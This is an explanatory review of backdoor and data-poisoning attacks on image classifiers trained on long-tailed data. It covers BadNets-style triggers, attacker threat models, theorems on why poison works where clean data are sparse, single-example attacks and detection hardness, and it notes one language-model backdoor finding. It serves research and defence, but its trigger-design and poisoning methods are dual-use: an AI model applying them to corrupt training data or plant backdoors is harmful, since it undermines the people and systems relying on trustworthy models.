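# Backdoor and poisoning attacks that exploit rare examples in long-tailed training data

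## Poisoned training data, triggers and the long tail

In data poisoning, an attacker adds false examples to a machine learning model's training data, or alters existing ones, so that the trained model makes the errors the attacker wants. A backdoor is a planted error that appears only when an input contains a chosen feature, called the trigger. Real datasets tend to be long-tailed, meaning that a few common kinds of example make up most of the data and many rare kinds appear only a handful of times each. Several research groups have argued that a small amount of poison has the most effect among the rare examples. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what "rare" means in each study and how much of the training process the attacker controls.

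### How a classifier learns, and where poison enters

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "truck" or "frog" for a photograph. To build one, developers collect examples, label each one, and run a training algorithm on a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters. For each example, the network outputs a probability for every class. A loss function measures the mismatch between those probabilities and the label as a single number, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce that number. After many passes over the data, the developers test the network on examples they held back and deploy it if it does well enough.

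The basic training algorithm minimises the sum of the losses on all training examples. A wrong label counts as much as a right one, because the algorithm has no other information about which labels are correct. A class with 5,000 examples contributes a hundred times as many terms to the sum as a class with 50, so the network can greatly reduce the total while doing badly on the small class.

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes data poisoning, where the attacker inserts or modifies training examples, from model poisoning, where the attacker controls the model and its parameters. Tampering with a model requires access to its parameters or the code that sets them, while an attacker can poison data just by getting examples into the training set. The victim's own algorithm then fits the false examples as closely as the true ones.

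Poisoned examples can be easy to insert into training data. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras et al., 2020) points out that outsiders can leave corrupted files on the web for harvesting bots to collect, or send samples straight to a spam filter. The survey describes an attack on a filter called SpamBayes in which the attacker sends messages full of words from legitimate mail. These messages enter the training set as spam, and the filter then scores legitimate mail as more suspicious. The attacker has nothing further to do, whereas a backdoor also requires someone or something to present the trigger to the finished model.

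### A sticker on a stop sign

The standard example is *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which started from 8,612 images of US traffic signs in three groups: stop signs, speed limits and warnings. Gu and colleagues copied stop-sign images, pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto each copy, and labelled the copies as speed limits. They then trained a network on the original images and the altered copies together. The square was the only consistent difference between the correctly labelled stop signs and the mislabelled ones, so the network could reach a low loss by learning to classify any stop sign with the square as a speed limit.

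The backdoored network classified 90.3% of stop signs with stickers as speed limit signs. Its average accuracy on ordinary images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained on clean data. The researchers also put a Post-it on a real stop sign and photographed it, and the network classified it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. In a companion experiment on handwritten digits, a single bright pixel in a corner worked as a trigger. Testing on held-out clean images cannot expose such a backdoor, because none of those images contains the trigger.

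Average accuracy can also hide damage to individual classes. When the sticker showed a bomb instead of a yellow square, average clean accuracy fell by about three points, to 87.1%, but accuracy on speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. Harm to a rare class can be even harder to see in the average if the test data contain few examples of that class.

*Hammer and Anvil* (2025) contrasts artificial triggers, such as stickers, with semantic triggers, which are natural features of the input, such as a car's green color. NIST describes backdoors as the only attacks that require control of both training and test data. That description fits artificial triggers better, because an attacker using a semantic trigger need not alter the image at test time, as *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) points out. Semantic triggers give attackers one reason to care about rare features, since a backdoor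 triggered by a common feature would activate constantly and ordinary testing would catch it.

Gu and colleagues changed labels, which is called dirty-label poisoning. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters the image but keeps its true label. According to *Where the Devil Hides* (2025), a study of backdoors in detectors of faked faces, clean-label poison is harder to spot, but its trigger is also harder for the model to associate with the target class (the class the attacker wants the model to assign to triggered inputs).

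### Four measures, and a long tail in numbers

An attacker wants both high clean accuracy and a high attack success rate. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the poisoned model classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that it assigns to the target class. For the yellow square, clean accuracy was 89.3% and the attack success rate was 90.3%.

The poisoning rate, r, is the share of the training set that is poisoned, and an attacker wants it low. In *Diversity Matters* (2026), the attacker replaces clean images, so a set of N training images contains rN poisoned ones, rounded down. Gu and colleagues instead added poisoned copies to an intact set, so copying 10% of the images makes about 9% of the enlarged set poisoned. The same number of poisoned images also gives a different rate depending on the size of the training set. In *RPP*, Lin,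 Yu and colleagues (2026) used 18 poisoned images, which made up 0.3% of a heavily imbalanced set of handwritten digits but would be 0.03% of the full set of 60,000.

The imbalance ratio (IR) is the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest. A balanced set has an IR of 1. According to *Mini-batch Sampling Strategies for Long-Tailed Image Classification* (2026), real datasets often have IRs from 10 to more than 1,000.

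Most experiments create a long tail by removing data from a balanced dataset, usually CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 small training photographs in each of ten classes. *ELF* (2020) describes the procedure. The first class is kept whole, and each following class is smaller than the one before by a constant factor, chosen to give the desired imbalance ratio (IR). For an IR of 100, the class at position k, counting from 0 to 9, keeps 5,000 × 0.01^(k/9) images, rounded down.

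| Class, by size | Training images | Share of the set | Usual group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 40.3% | head |
| 2 | 2,997 | 24.2% | head |
| 3 | 1,796 | 14.5% | head |
| 4 | 1,077 | 8.7% | middle |
| 5 | 645 | 5.2% | middle |
| 6 | 387 | 3.1% | middle |
| 7 | 232 | 1.9% | middle |
| 8 | 139 | 1.1% | tail |
| 9 | 83 | 0.7% | tail |
| 10 | 50 | 0.4% | tail |
| Total | 12,406 | 100% | |

The three head classes hold 79% of the images and the three tail classes about 2%. This grouping is a convention taken from *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025), which also gives a cut-off of 250 images that would move the class with 232 images into the tail. The test set is balanced, so each class counts for a tenth of the measured accuracy regardless of its number of training images.

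A poisoning rate of 1% here means 124 images. If the attacker gives all of them the label of the smallest class, they outnumber that class's genuine examples by more than two to one.

Distributions with the same IR can have different shapes, so two studies that both report "IR 100" may have trained on quite different data. Lin and colleagues also use step imbalance, in which one class in ten stays large and the other nine shrink to the same small size. Starting from 5,000 images per class, step imbalance with an IR of 100 leaves 5,450 images instead of 12,406.

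### Three things called "the tail"

The tail in the table above consists of classes with few training examples. An attack aimed at these classes exploits the network's tendency to predict large classes when uncertain. Lin and colleagues assume such an attacker, who takes images from small classes, adds a trigger and relabels them as the largest class.

Examples can also be rare within a class. A dataset may have many dogs but few white ones, or many smiling faces and many very young faces but few that are both. Ma, Chen and colleagues, in *Compositional Attribute Imbalance in Vision Datasets*, tagged the images in twelve datasets with attributes such as colour and texture and found many combinations that only a few images share. This was true even in CIFAR-100, which has exactly 500 training images in every class. Han, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Is It Possible to Backdoor Face Forgery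 Detection with Natural Triggers?*, used one such rare combination, a broad smile on a young face, as a trigger.

The remaining sense concerns how much clean data lies near a single input. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, define an edge-case set as labelled examples whose inputs all have a probability of at most p under the data distribution, for some small p above zero. They exclude p = 0 because inputs wholly outside the distribution are easier to detect. The definition places no condition on the labels. One of their examples is a photograph of a Southwest Airlines plane, labelled "truck". People recognise the plane at once, and "airplane" is a full-sized class in CIFAR-10, but the training set has no planes in that livery. Wang, Li and Wong (2026), in *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack*, use a related idea, density, which they measure among the features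 a network computes. They slightly alter ordinary photographs so that their features fall where clean data are sparse, rather than looking for unusual photographs.

The three kinds of rarity overlap, since a class of 50 images will often cover its region of the input space thinly, but one can occur without another. Fifty near-identical images of one rare object form a dense cluster, while a class of 5,000 can include images with no close neighbours. An attack that relies on the pull of a large class loses that advantage once the classes are equal in size, whereas the mislabelled Southwest plane does not depend on unequal classes. Han and colleagues attacked a detector with only two classes, real and fake, so adding more images of either would not by itself make the smile-and-youth combination common. Success against one kind of tail is therefore weak evidence about another. The same is true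 of defences, since giving small classes more weight in training does not specifically help with white dogs.

### What each study lets the attacker control

The strongest attacker controls the training itself. Gu and colleagues considered a customer who outsources training to a cloud company, and they let the dishonest trainer change the learning settings or even write the parameters by hand. Their attacks mostly used poisoned data, though in some of the digit experiments they also had to adjust settings to make training work. Pang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Tailed Backdoor Attack Using Dynamic Data Augmentation Operations*, likewise assume an attacker who can "totally control the training process". Someone who only supplied the data could not carry out their method, because it trains the trigger generator and the classifier together and chooses separately how to crop, rotate or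 otherwise distort the clean and the poisoned images.

In federated learning, a central server sends the current model to many participants, such as phones. Each trains it on private data and sends back an updated version, and the server averages the results. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, the attacker fully controls one or several participants. Averaging would normally dilute a corrupted update, but the attacker can enlarge it to compensate, by a factor of ten if ten participants of equal weight take part in that round. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues assume that attackers make up 0.5–1% of participants. They test attackers who can only swap their local data and attackers who can send back any model they like. Goldblum and colleagues observe that such attackers fully control their own data and updates but hold only a small share of the total data.

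The data-only attacker changes some training examples but can neither see nor alter the model or its training. *Where the Devil Hides* argues that this is the practical assumption, because outside suppliers can easily modify data but can hardly interfere with the rest of the process. Data-only attackers vary widely in how much they know about the training data. The attacker in *Diversity Matters* can inspect the entire clean training set before choosing which images to poison, while the one in Han and colleagues' study has never seen the training data and contributes generated faces.

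| Study | Control | Further powers or knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | all of training | may set parameters directly; mainly poisons data |
| Pang and colleagues | all of training | trains trigger and model together |
| *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* | one or several participants | may send back an enlarged update |
| Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues | 0.5–1% of participants | swaps local data, or sends back any model |
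| Lin and colleagues | data only | knows the rough class distribution |
| Wang, Li and Wong | data only | uses clean data to fit a stand-in classifier and estimate density |
| *Diversity Matters* | data only | sees the whole clean training set |
| Han and colleagues | data only | has no access to the original training data |

All four data-only attackers in the table also choose the labels of their poisoned examples, so none of these results covers a supplier whose labels someone else checks.

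Papers sometimes overlook these differences. Lin and colleagues cite the 2020 edge-case study and the 2024 study by Pang and colleagues together as evidence that small classes are especially susceptible to data poisoning. The edge-case study concerns improbable inputs from classes of any size, and its attackers are participants in joint training. Pang and colleagues assume an attacker who controls the whole training process, and they argue that imbalance makes the attack harder. If the attacker picks images at random from the ten classes tabulated above, a rate of 1% draws about 50 from the largest class and, on average, half an image from the smallest, so the model gets almost no training in classifying triggered images from the smallest class as the target. Lin and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about imbalance, but their attacker takes images only from the small classes and relabels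 them as the largest. The two findings can both be true because the attackers use different methods.

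## Mathematical arguments that poison works best where clean data are sparse

Dirty-label poisoning mixes false labels with true ones, and a trained model's prediction for an input depends on which labels predominate among nearby training examples. Where clean examples are scarce, a few false labels can outweigh the true ones. Researchers have turned this intuition into several theorems, but most rest on strong assumptions about the learner, and one of the proofs contains an error.

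### The share of false labels at an input

Wang, Li and Wong treat a poisoned training set as a mixture of two sources. Let p(x) be the density of clean inputs at a point x, q(x) the density of triggered inputs there, and m(x) the probability that a clean input at x belongs to the target class. Clean examples then contribute (1 − r)p(x) to the mixture at x, and poisoned examples contribute rq(x). A fraction m(x) of the clean examples bear the target label, and so do all the poisoned ones. The share of target labels at x is therefore

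[(1 − r)p(x)m(x) + rq(x)] / [(1 − r)p(x) + rq(x)].

An ideal learner, with unlimited data and enough flexibility to match the label frequencies at every input, would output this share as its probability for the target class.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 training images are poisoned (r = 1%), and all 100 show a red hat. Some clean images from other classes also show a red hat, and the hat is the only feature the learner can use.

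| Clean images with the hat | Target labels among all images with the hat | Share of clean images that show the hat |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 4.8% | 20.2% |
| 500 | 16.7% | 5.1% |
| 100 | 50.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 90.9% | 0.1% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |

The attack fails with 2,000 clean hat images, when about 5% of all hat images have the target label, but succeeds with 10, when 91% do. In the first case, the attacker would need more than 2,000 poisoned images to give most hat images the target label. The model would then misclassify ordinary images that show the hat, which make up a fifth of all ordinary images.

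Sparse data thus help with both of the attacker's aims, a high attack success rate and unchanged clean accuracy. Wang, Li and Wong use an average to measure how far an attack misses each aim. The damage is the average rise in the target class's probability on clean inputs, and the failure is the average amount by which that probability falls short of 1 on triggered inputs. They observe that both shrink as the triggered inputs move away from the clean data. Multiplying out their expressions gives (1 − r) × damage = r × failure, where r is the poisoning rate, so at a fixed rate, reducing one reduces the other in proportion.

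The same identity limits how far clean accuracy can fall. The failure cannot exceed 1, so the damage cannot exceed r/(1 − r), which is about 1% when r is 1%. An ideal learner's clean accuracy can fall by at most twice that, wherever the attacker puts the poison. So at low poisoning rates, low density matters mainly because it makes the attack succeed.

The formula has no term for class size, so a small class matters only because its part of the input space is thinly covered by clean data. Suppose a natural feature occurs in half the images of one class and nowhere else. In the long-tailed version of CIFAR-10 described earlier, 25 images would have the feature if the class were the smallest, and 2,500 if it were the largest. If an attacker adds 100 poisoned images with the feature, 80% of the images that have it carry the target label in the smallest class, but only about 4% do in the largest.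 With a sticker that appears in no clean image, the share is 100% for both classes. The formula therefore predicts that an attacker needs few poisoned images to hijack natural features of small classes, but not that small classes are more exposed to artificial triggers.

Real networks are not ideal learners. No two photographs are identical, so label frequencies cannot be measured for any single image, and the network has to group images by features it has learned. Wang, Li and Wong defend the assumption of an ideal learner by arguing that large networks can approximate any function. Their experiment on this point shrank the attacker's stand-in classifier on CIFAR-10 from 1.2 million to 262,000 parameters but did not weaken the victim's network. Attack success before any repair stayed above 99%, so an attacker can evidently manage with a crude stand-in, but the experiment provides little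 evidence about victims that fall short of the ideal.

Wang, Li and Wong's main comparison is also only loosely tied to density. At r = 0.5% on CIFAR-10, their density-guided trigger succeeded 97.8% of the time, compared with 48.3% for SSBA, which hides a coded message in faint noise, and 5.1% for BppAttack, which slightly coarsens an image's colours. But the plain BadNets patch reached 100%. A conspicuous patch already moves images to where there are no clean images, so careful placement adds little until someone tries to repair the model, which is where they report their largest advantage.

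### The best direction for a fixed trigger

The mixture formula allows any kind of trigger. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Xian and colleagues, 2024) studies a narrower case with two classes, in which the attacker adds the same vector to every poisoned input, like overlaying one faint pattern on every poisoned photograph. A data-only attacker poisons each training example with probability r by adding the vector and assigning the target label.

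They assume that the density of each class never rises as one moves away from the class average in a straight line. Bell curves satisfy this, while a class made up of several separate clumps may not, although the proof needs the condition only at large distances. They also assume a reasonably smooth loss function. A model's risk is its expected loss when its predicted probabilities are compared with the correct ones. Provided the trigger is long compared with any part of the gap between the classes that it runs along, they prove for any finite training set that

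risk on clean inputs ≤ R/(1 − r) + C[h/(1 − r)]^a

risk on triggered inputs ≤ R/r + C[h/r]^a.

Here R is the model's risk on the poisoned mixture it trained on, and C and a are constants that depend on the loss. The density enters through h, the probability that a clean example lies at least a quarter of the trigger's length from its class average along the trigger's direction. If the classes differ, h is the larger of the two probabilities. When h is small, few clean examples lie as far out in that direction as the poisoned ones.

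The bounds suggest that an attack's success depends mainly on the poisoning rate, the trigger's length and direction, and the distribution of the clean data. A low r hurts the attacker in the second bound, which multiplies R by 1/r (100 at r = 1%). A longer trigger lowers h and so improves both bounds. For a given length, the best direction is the one in which the clean density falls fastest. Wang, Xian and colleagues also prove lower bounds, which rise with the density of clean data around the shifted class average. If the trigger shifts that average into a dense region, the risk therefore remains substantial even after the model has learned the mixture well.

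If each class follows a bell curve, the density falls fastest in the direction of smallest variance. Suppose the data have a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 0.1 in another, and the trigger has length 0.5. Along the first direction, the trigger moves the class centre half a standard deviation, to where the density is still 88% of its peak. Along the second, it moves the centre five standard deviations, to where the density is about four millionths of the peak. According to the theorem, the low-variance direction minimises both risks. The proof establishes this only for the bounds on those risks, which is a slightly weaker result because the upper and lower bounds do not coincide.

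In that best direction, the squared length of the trigger must grow in proportion to the logarithm of n, the number of training examples. The requirement rises because more data make a clean model more accurate, and Wang, Xian and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the poisoned model improves as quickly. Going from 10,000 examples to a million makes the necessary trigger only about 22% longer.

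The requirement disappears if the clean data lie only in a subspace. For example, if all the data on a sheet of paper lie on one horizontal line, any vertical shift, however small, moves an input to where there are no clean data, so h is zero and the second term vanishes from both bounds. Wang, Xian and colleagues suggest that this explains triggers too faint for people to see, since images occupy only a small part of the space of possible pixel values. The corner pixel that Gu and colleagues used as a trigger on handwritten digits is a rough example of an unused direction, since it is nearly always black in clean images.

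However, "successful" here means only that the poisoned model's risks stay within some constant multiple of the clean model's as n grows, and the constant can be enormous. The result for subspaces also requires a learner that can change its answer completely over a very short distance. The fainter the trigger, the more abrupt this change must be, and the constant can obscure how much data the learner needs to achieve it.

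### Tests of the direction theorem

Wang, Xian and colleagues first simulated two classes in two dimensions, with 100 training examples and r = 20%. They tested triggers of three lengths at five angles on a simple learner that averages the labels of nearby examples. Longer triggers worked better, and the error on triggered inputs was lowest when the trigger pointed in the low-variance direction, as predicted. But that direction was also perpendicular to the line joining the two classes, so the simulation cannot separate the effect of low density from that of avoiding the class difference. Placing the class gap along the low-variance axis would have tested this.

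Their image experiments better support the claim about length. They put a small square in the corner of images at r = 5% and varied its pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255.

| Pixel value of the square | 1 | 3 | 10 | 15 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits: attack success | 72% | 91% | 97% | 97% | 99% |
| Handwritten digits: clean accuracy | 82% | 89% | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10: attack success | 51% | 62% | 80% | 87% | 99% |
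| CIFAR-10: clean accuracy | 82% | 81% | 87% | 90% | 93% |

Faint squares worked less well and also reduced clean accuracy more, which fits the idea that the same property helps the attack succeed and preserves clean accuracy. At r = 5%, an ideal learner could lose at most about 10.5 points of clean accuracy, but the digit classifier with the faintest square was 17 points less accurate than the one with the brightest. The real network apparently struggled to separate clean images from nearly identical poisoned ones.

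To examine direction, they plotted how far four existing attacks moved CIFAR-10 data along each dimension, divided by that dimension's standard deviation. Three attacks produced larger values in low-variance dimensions, and BadNets did not. Dividing by the standard deviation alone inflates the values in low-variance dimensions, and the plots do not relate direction to attack success. Although BadNets did not show this pattern, it reached 100% attack success on CIFAR-10 at every poisoning rate tried in the later comparison by Wang, Li and Wong.

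### A single poisoned example

The bounds are uninformative when the attacker adds one example to a training set of n, because 1/r is then n. Wang, Xian and colleagues left open whether an attack can succeed as the poisoning rate shrinks towards zero. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that one example can be enough, even if the attacker has seen none of the clean data. The attacker must still know some general facts, including the size of the training set, the learning algorithm and a limit R on the length of any clean input.

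For a linear classifier, which adds up weighted inputs and checks the sign of the total, the method is to pick a random direction and place one very long example along it. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to most data. If τ is the largest cosine between the chosen direction and any clean example, the poisoned example's length must exceed

½[nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C)],

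where C now stands for the weight that training gives to errors relative to its penalty on large parameters. With 10,000 clean examples and τ = 0.05, the poisoned example must be about 500 times as long as the limit R, and the trigger added at test time is also large. The authors found that much shorter examples worked on real datasets, but they deliberately did not study whether a filter for unusual data would catch them.

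The attacker again benefits if no clean example extends along the chosen direction. τ can then go to zero, and the required length falls to 1/√C, however large the training set. Peinemann and colleagues also prove that, in this case, the poisoned linear model gives exactly the same outputs as the clean one on clean data, because the poison changes only the weight on a direction in which clean inputs have no component.

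### From adversarial examples to backdoors

Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues relate backdoors on edge-case examples to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a trained network err. They prove that if such alterations exist for a set of edge-case examples, then under a certain condition a backdoor exists too. That is, some setting of the network's weights gives the attacker's labels on the edge-case examples and the correct labels on the clean ones.

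The proof changes a single layer of a fully connected network. The earlier layers turn each example into a list of numbers, its activations, which the chosen layer multiplies by a matrix of weights. The attacker looks for a new matrix that gives the same output as the old one for every clean example. For each edge-case example, the new matrix must give the output that the old one gave for the adversarial version of that example. The later layers don't change, so the network makes the same error on the edge-case example as it did on the adversarial version. To find the matrix, the attacker solves a system of linear equations, with one set for each example.

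A solution is guaranteed if the activations of all the examples are linearly independent, meaning that no example's activations are a weighted sum of the others'. This rank condition requires the layer to have at least as many inputs as there are examples, counting both clean and edge-case examples. The final layer of the network that Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 has 512 inputs, but there are 50,000 training images. The condition could hold for a few hundred of those images, but the theorem would then protect the network's answers only on that subset.

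Once the condition holds, the attacker hardly needs the adversarial examples. Linearly independent activations let the attacker choose any output for each example, so the new matrix could give a Southwest plane the same output as an ordinary truck. The adversarial examples add a limit on the size of the change. If each alteration is smaller than ε and there are k edge-case examples, the weights need to change by at most ε√k/σ, where σ is the smallest singular value of the matrix of activations. A small σ means that the examples are close to linearly dependent. The paper concludes that defending against backdoors is at least as hard as defending against adversarial examples. The argument for that conclusion is much weaker if the rank condition produces backdoors by itself.

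Rarity affects the lower bound on the change in the weights. If an edge-case example and a clean example have almost the same activations, the new matrix must alter the output for one and preserve it for the other, which takes a large change. The bound is inversely proportional to the distance between the two, so the construction fails as the distance approaches zero. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues call this an indirect justification for using edge-case examples. It is indirect because a low lower bound permits a small change but does not guarantee one. The upper bound depends on all the examples, and two nearly identical clean images can make σ tiny even if every edge-case example is far from the rest.

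The theorem also shows only that certain weights exist. An attacker who can write the weights could install them, but the proof doesn't show that ordinary training on poisoned data would produce them. For attacks that only change the data, the theorem is weaker evidence than the mixture formula, which at least describes what a learner would learn from the data.

### Do rare backdoors escape detection?

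Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues add two propositions about detection. The first concerns a defender who has a network and a function that gives the correct answer for every input, and wants to know whether the two ever disagree. They show how to turn any 3-SAT problem, which asks whether a list of logical conditions can all be satisfied, into a network that gives a nonzero output for some input exactly when the conditions can be satisfied. Checking for disagreement is therefore NP-hard, so a method that was fast in every case would also be fast for a large family of problems widely believed to have no fast solution. This is a worst-case result and does not show that typical trained networks are hard to check. It also does not depend on the backdoor being rare, and it does not cover defenders who inspect the training data, since they are solving a different problem.

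The second proposition does concern rarity, but its proof is wrong as written. Inputs are points in a cube with n coordinates, each drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. One network outputs zero everywhere in the cube, and the other outputs a positive number where the coordinates average more than ½ and zero elsewhere. The authors treat this disagreement as a backdoor and use Hoeffding's inequality to argue that its region occupies at most e^(−n/2) of the cube. But the average of uniform coordinates is as likely to be above ½ as below it, so the region takes up half the cube for every n, and a search from a random starting point would begin inside it half the time.

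Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that an average exceeds its expected value by a margin t at e^(−2nt²). The expected value here is ½, so the margin is zero and the bound is only 1. A bound of e^(−n/2) would require a margin of ½, which only the corner with every coordinate equal to 1 achieves. The full proof in the appendix uses the same threshold and contains the same mistake.

Raising the threshold from ½ to ¾ fixes the problem. The margin is then ¼, and the region occupies at most e^(−n/8) of the cube. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 numbers, that share would be smaller than 10^(−166). Outside the region, both networks output zero and small changes to the input don't change either output, so a search that relies on such changes has no guidance.

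Even the repaired proposition covers only a pair of networks built for the proof. Trained image classifiers are seldom flat over nearly all their inputs, and a defender can start searching from real photographs instead of random points. A region that takes up a tiny part of the uniform cube may still be common among photographs, since photographs also fill only a tiny part of the cube. The argument shows that some rare backdoors defeat one kind of search, but experiments are needed to determine how hard edge-case poison is to detect in practice.

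### Capacity and learners that adapt

A sparse region helps the attacker only if the model can treat it differently from its surroundings. The ideal learner of the mixture formula could do this at once, but a classifier that separates two classes with one threshold on a single measurement could not. It cannot relabel an empty gap in the middle of a class's range without also relabelling everything on one side of the gap, however much poison the attacker puts there.

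Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, define memorisation capacity as, roughly, the number of extra sets of inputs, irrelevant to the ordinary data, that a family of classifiers can learn on top of the correct classification. If this capacity is zero on the inputs that the attacker's allowed triggers can produce, no backdoor attack can succeed under their definition. If it is k, where k is at least one, the attacker can plant k backdoors at once, each with its own trigger. Low data density therefore helps the attacker only when the model has spare capacity.

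Linear classifiers have spare capacity when the data fill only a subspace. According to Peinemann and colleagues, the number of poisoned examples in Manoj and Blum's guarantee does not grow with the training set but can still be very large. It scales with the number of input dimensions divided by the permitted error on triggered inputs. For images represented by 3,072 numbers and an error of 1%, that is on the order of 300,000 examples, six times the size of CIFAR-10's training set. Practical attacks need far fewer examples than the proof requires.

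In simulations of joint training, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues found that the wider an image classifier was, the easier it was to backdoor. Text classifiers behaved similarly. Cutting capacity could therefore serve as a defence, but the smaller models were also worse at their ordinary task.

A learner's capacity is only part of what matters. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) compare two models on the same poisoned data. Both classes follow bell curves, and the attacker adds a fixed trigger to some examples of one class and relabels them. The first model is linear. The second adds a squared term along one direction. Seddik and Seddik set this to the direction most sensitive to the trigger, so that the model serves as an idealised version of a network that learns its own features.

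In the linear model, poison tilts the weights in proportion to the poisoning rate times the trigger's strength. A triggered test input multiplies that tilt by the trigger's strength again, so the total push is proportional to rate × strength². In the second model, the squared term grows with rate × strength², and a triggered input multiplies it by strength² again, so the push is proportional to rate × strength⁴. The clean data are equally sparse in both models, but to keep the same push with 100 times fewer poisoned examples, an attacker needs a trigger 10 times as strong in the linear model and only about 3.2 times as strong in the second.

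When the poisoning rate is small, clean accuracy in both models changes only in proportion to the square of that rate, whatever the trigger's direction. This agrees with the limit derived from the mixture formula, which shows that a small amount of poison does little visible harm even where data are dense. Attack success also has a ceiling below 100%, because some triggered inputs remain on the wrong side of the boundary however strong the trigger is. Under Seddik and Seddik's formula, that ceiling is always at least about 97.7%.

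Their text contradicts their formula about which trigger directions need the least strength. In the formula, if the trigger follows one of the data's main axes of variation, the necessary strength is proportional to the data's standard deviation along that axis. A low-variance direction therefore needs the least strength, as Wang, Xian and colleagues found, but the text says that high-variance directions need less. The experiments with the squared-term model used only the direction of highest variance, to represent a stealthy attacker. By the formula, that direction needs the most strength, and the experiments did not compare it with others. The points labelled with the names of image datasets also came from bell curves fitted to those datasets instead of the images themselves, though a separate experiment with neural networks showed the same advantage for models that learn features.

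Seddik and Seddik wanted to explain a 2025 finding by Souly and colleagues that the number of malicious documents needed to backdoor a language model stays nearly constant as the training data grow. Their theory explains this only in part. If the dataset becomes 100 times larger and the number of poisoned examples stays fixed, the theory requires a trigger about three times as strong, whereas a full explanation would allow the trigger to stay the same.

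## Measurements of rare examples in real datasets

According to the mixture formula, a few false labels can outweigh the correct ones where clean data are sparse. The practical effect depends on how much of a real dataset is sparse and how strongly a network responds to a single example. Researchers have measured both, often for reasons that had little to do with attacks.

### Why accurate learners memorise single examples

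Neural networks usually fit nearly all their training labels, including the wrong ones. Feldman (2019) argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that a learner has to fit them this closely to be as accurate as possible on long-tailed data. In Feldman's model, each class is a mixture of subpopulations, a few common and many rare. The class "bird", for example, might include different species photographed from different angles. The learner doesn't know in advance which subpopulations are common, and it can't reliably label one until it has seen an example from it.

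Suppose that one of n training examples is the only one of its kind. Memorising its label will help if the example comes from a subpopulation that makes up about 1/n of all data, because similar inputs will appear again, but not if it is an oddity that will practically never recur. The learner can't tell these cases apart from a single example, so it does best to memorise both.

Feldman's main theorem puts a price on failing to do so. A learner's expected error exceeds the lowest achievable error by at least τ times the expected number of one-of-a-kind training examples that it gets wrong, where

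τ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)].

Here α is the frequency of a subpopulation, and E averages over the frequencies it might have. The ratio is the average frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared exactly once in the training set. If hardly any subpopulations have frequencies near 1/n, τ is negligible and memorising has almost no benefit.

The paper works out the case of 50,000 examples and 50,000 subpopulations, in which the i-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/i. In this case, τ is about 0.47/n, and about 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subpopulation. With ten equally common classes, a learner that could only guess the labels of those examples would have an error rate about 7 percentage points above the optimal rate of about 15%.

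The argument also covers wrong labels. If a mislabelled image has hundreds of correctly labelled lookalikes, the learner can infer the right label from them and should ignore the wrong one, but without lookalikes it has no evidence that the label is wrong. *SoK* (2023), an overview of research on memorisation, notes that mislabelled samples are statistically indistinguishable from useful examples of rare subpopulations during training. Feldman's result for noisy data assumes that the given label is the most likely to be correct. An attacker who concentrates on rare examples can make that assumption false, but a network trained in the usual way will still fit the labels.

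### Memorisation and influence scores

To test the theory on real images, Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, estimated two scores:

memorisation of training example i = P(i classified correctly, with i in the training set) − P(i classified correctly, with i left out)

influence of i on test example j = P(j classified correctly, with i in the training set) − P(j classified correctly, with i left out).

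The probabilities reflect randomness in training, such as in the network's starting parameters. A memorisation score near 1 means the network gets the example right only if it has trained on it. A score near 0 usually means the other examples are enough for the network to get it right.

Measuring these scores directly would take millions of training runs, because each example has to be left out many times. Feldman and Zhang instead trained 4,000 networks on CIFAR-100 and 2,000 on ImageNet, a set of about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained each network on a random 70% of the images. Each CIFAR-100 image was therefore in the training set for about 2,800 networks and left out for about 1,200, and comparing these two groups for each image let them score every image using the same networks. Because an image has fewer similar images in 70% of the data than in the full set,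 the scores probably overstate memorisation a little.

On CIFAR-100, 18,099 of the 50,000 training images had memorisation scores above 0.25. On ImageNet, about 32% of images scored at least 0.3. Removing those images lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number at random. The high-scoring images were a mixture of unusual but valid examples, outliers and mislabelled pictures, as the theory predicts.

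Feldman and Zhang then looked for pairs of training and test images from the same class in which the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test image.

| | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| High-influence pairs | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Test images in those pairs | 888 (8.9% of the test set) | 1,462 (2.9%) |
| Test images influenced by only one training image | 774 | 1,298 |

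They removed all the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs, at most 2% of the training set, and retrained. Accuracy on the 888 test images in those pairs fell from 72.1% to 45.4%. This accounts for nearly all of the drop in accuracy on the whole test set, from 76.1% to 73.5%. Accuracy on the other 9,112 test images fell by less than 0.2 points.

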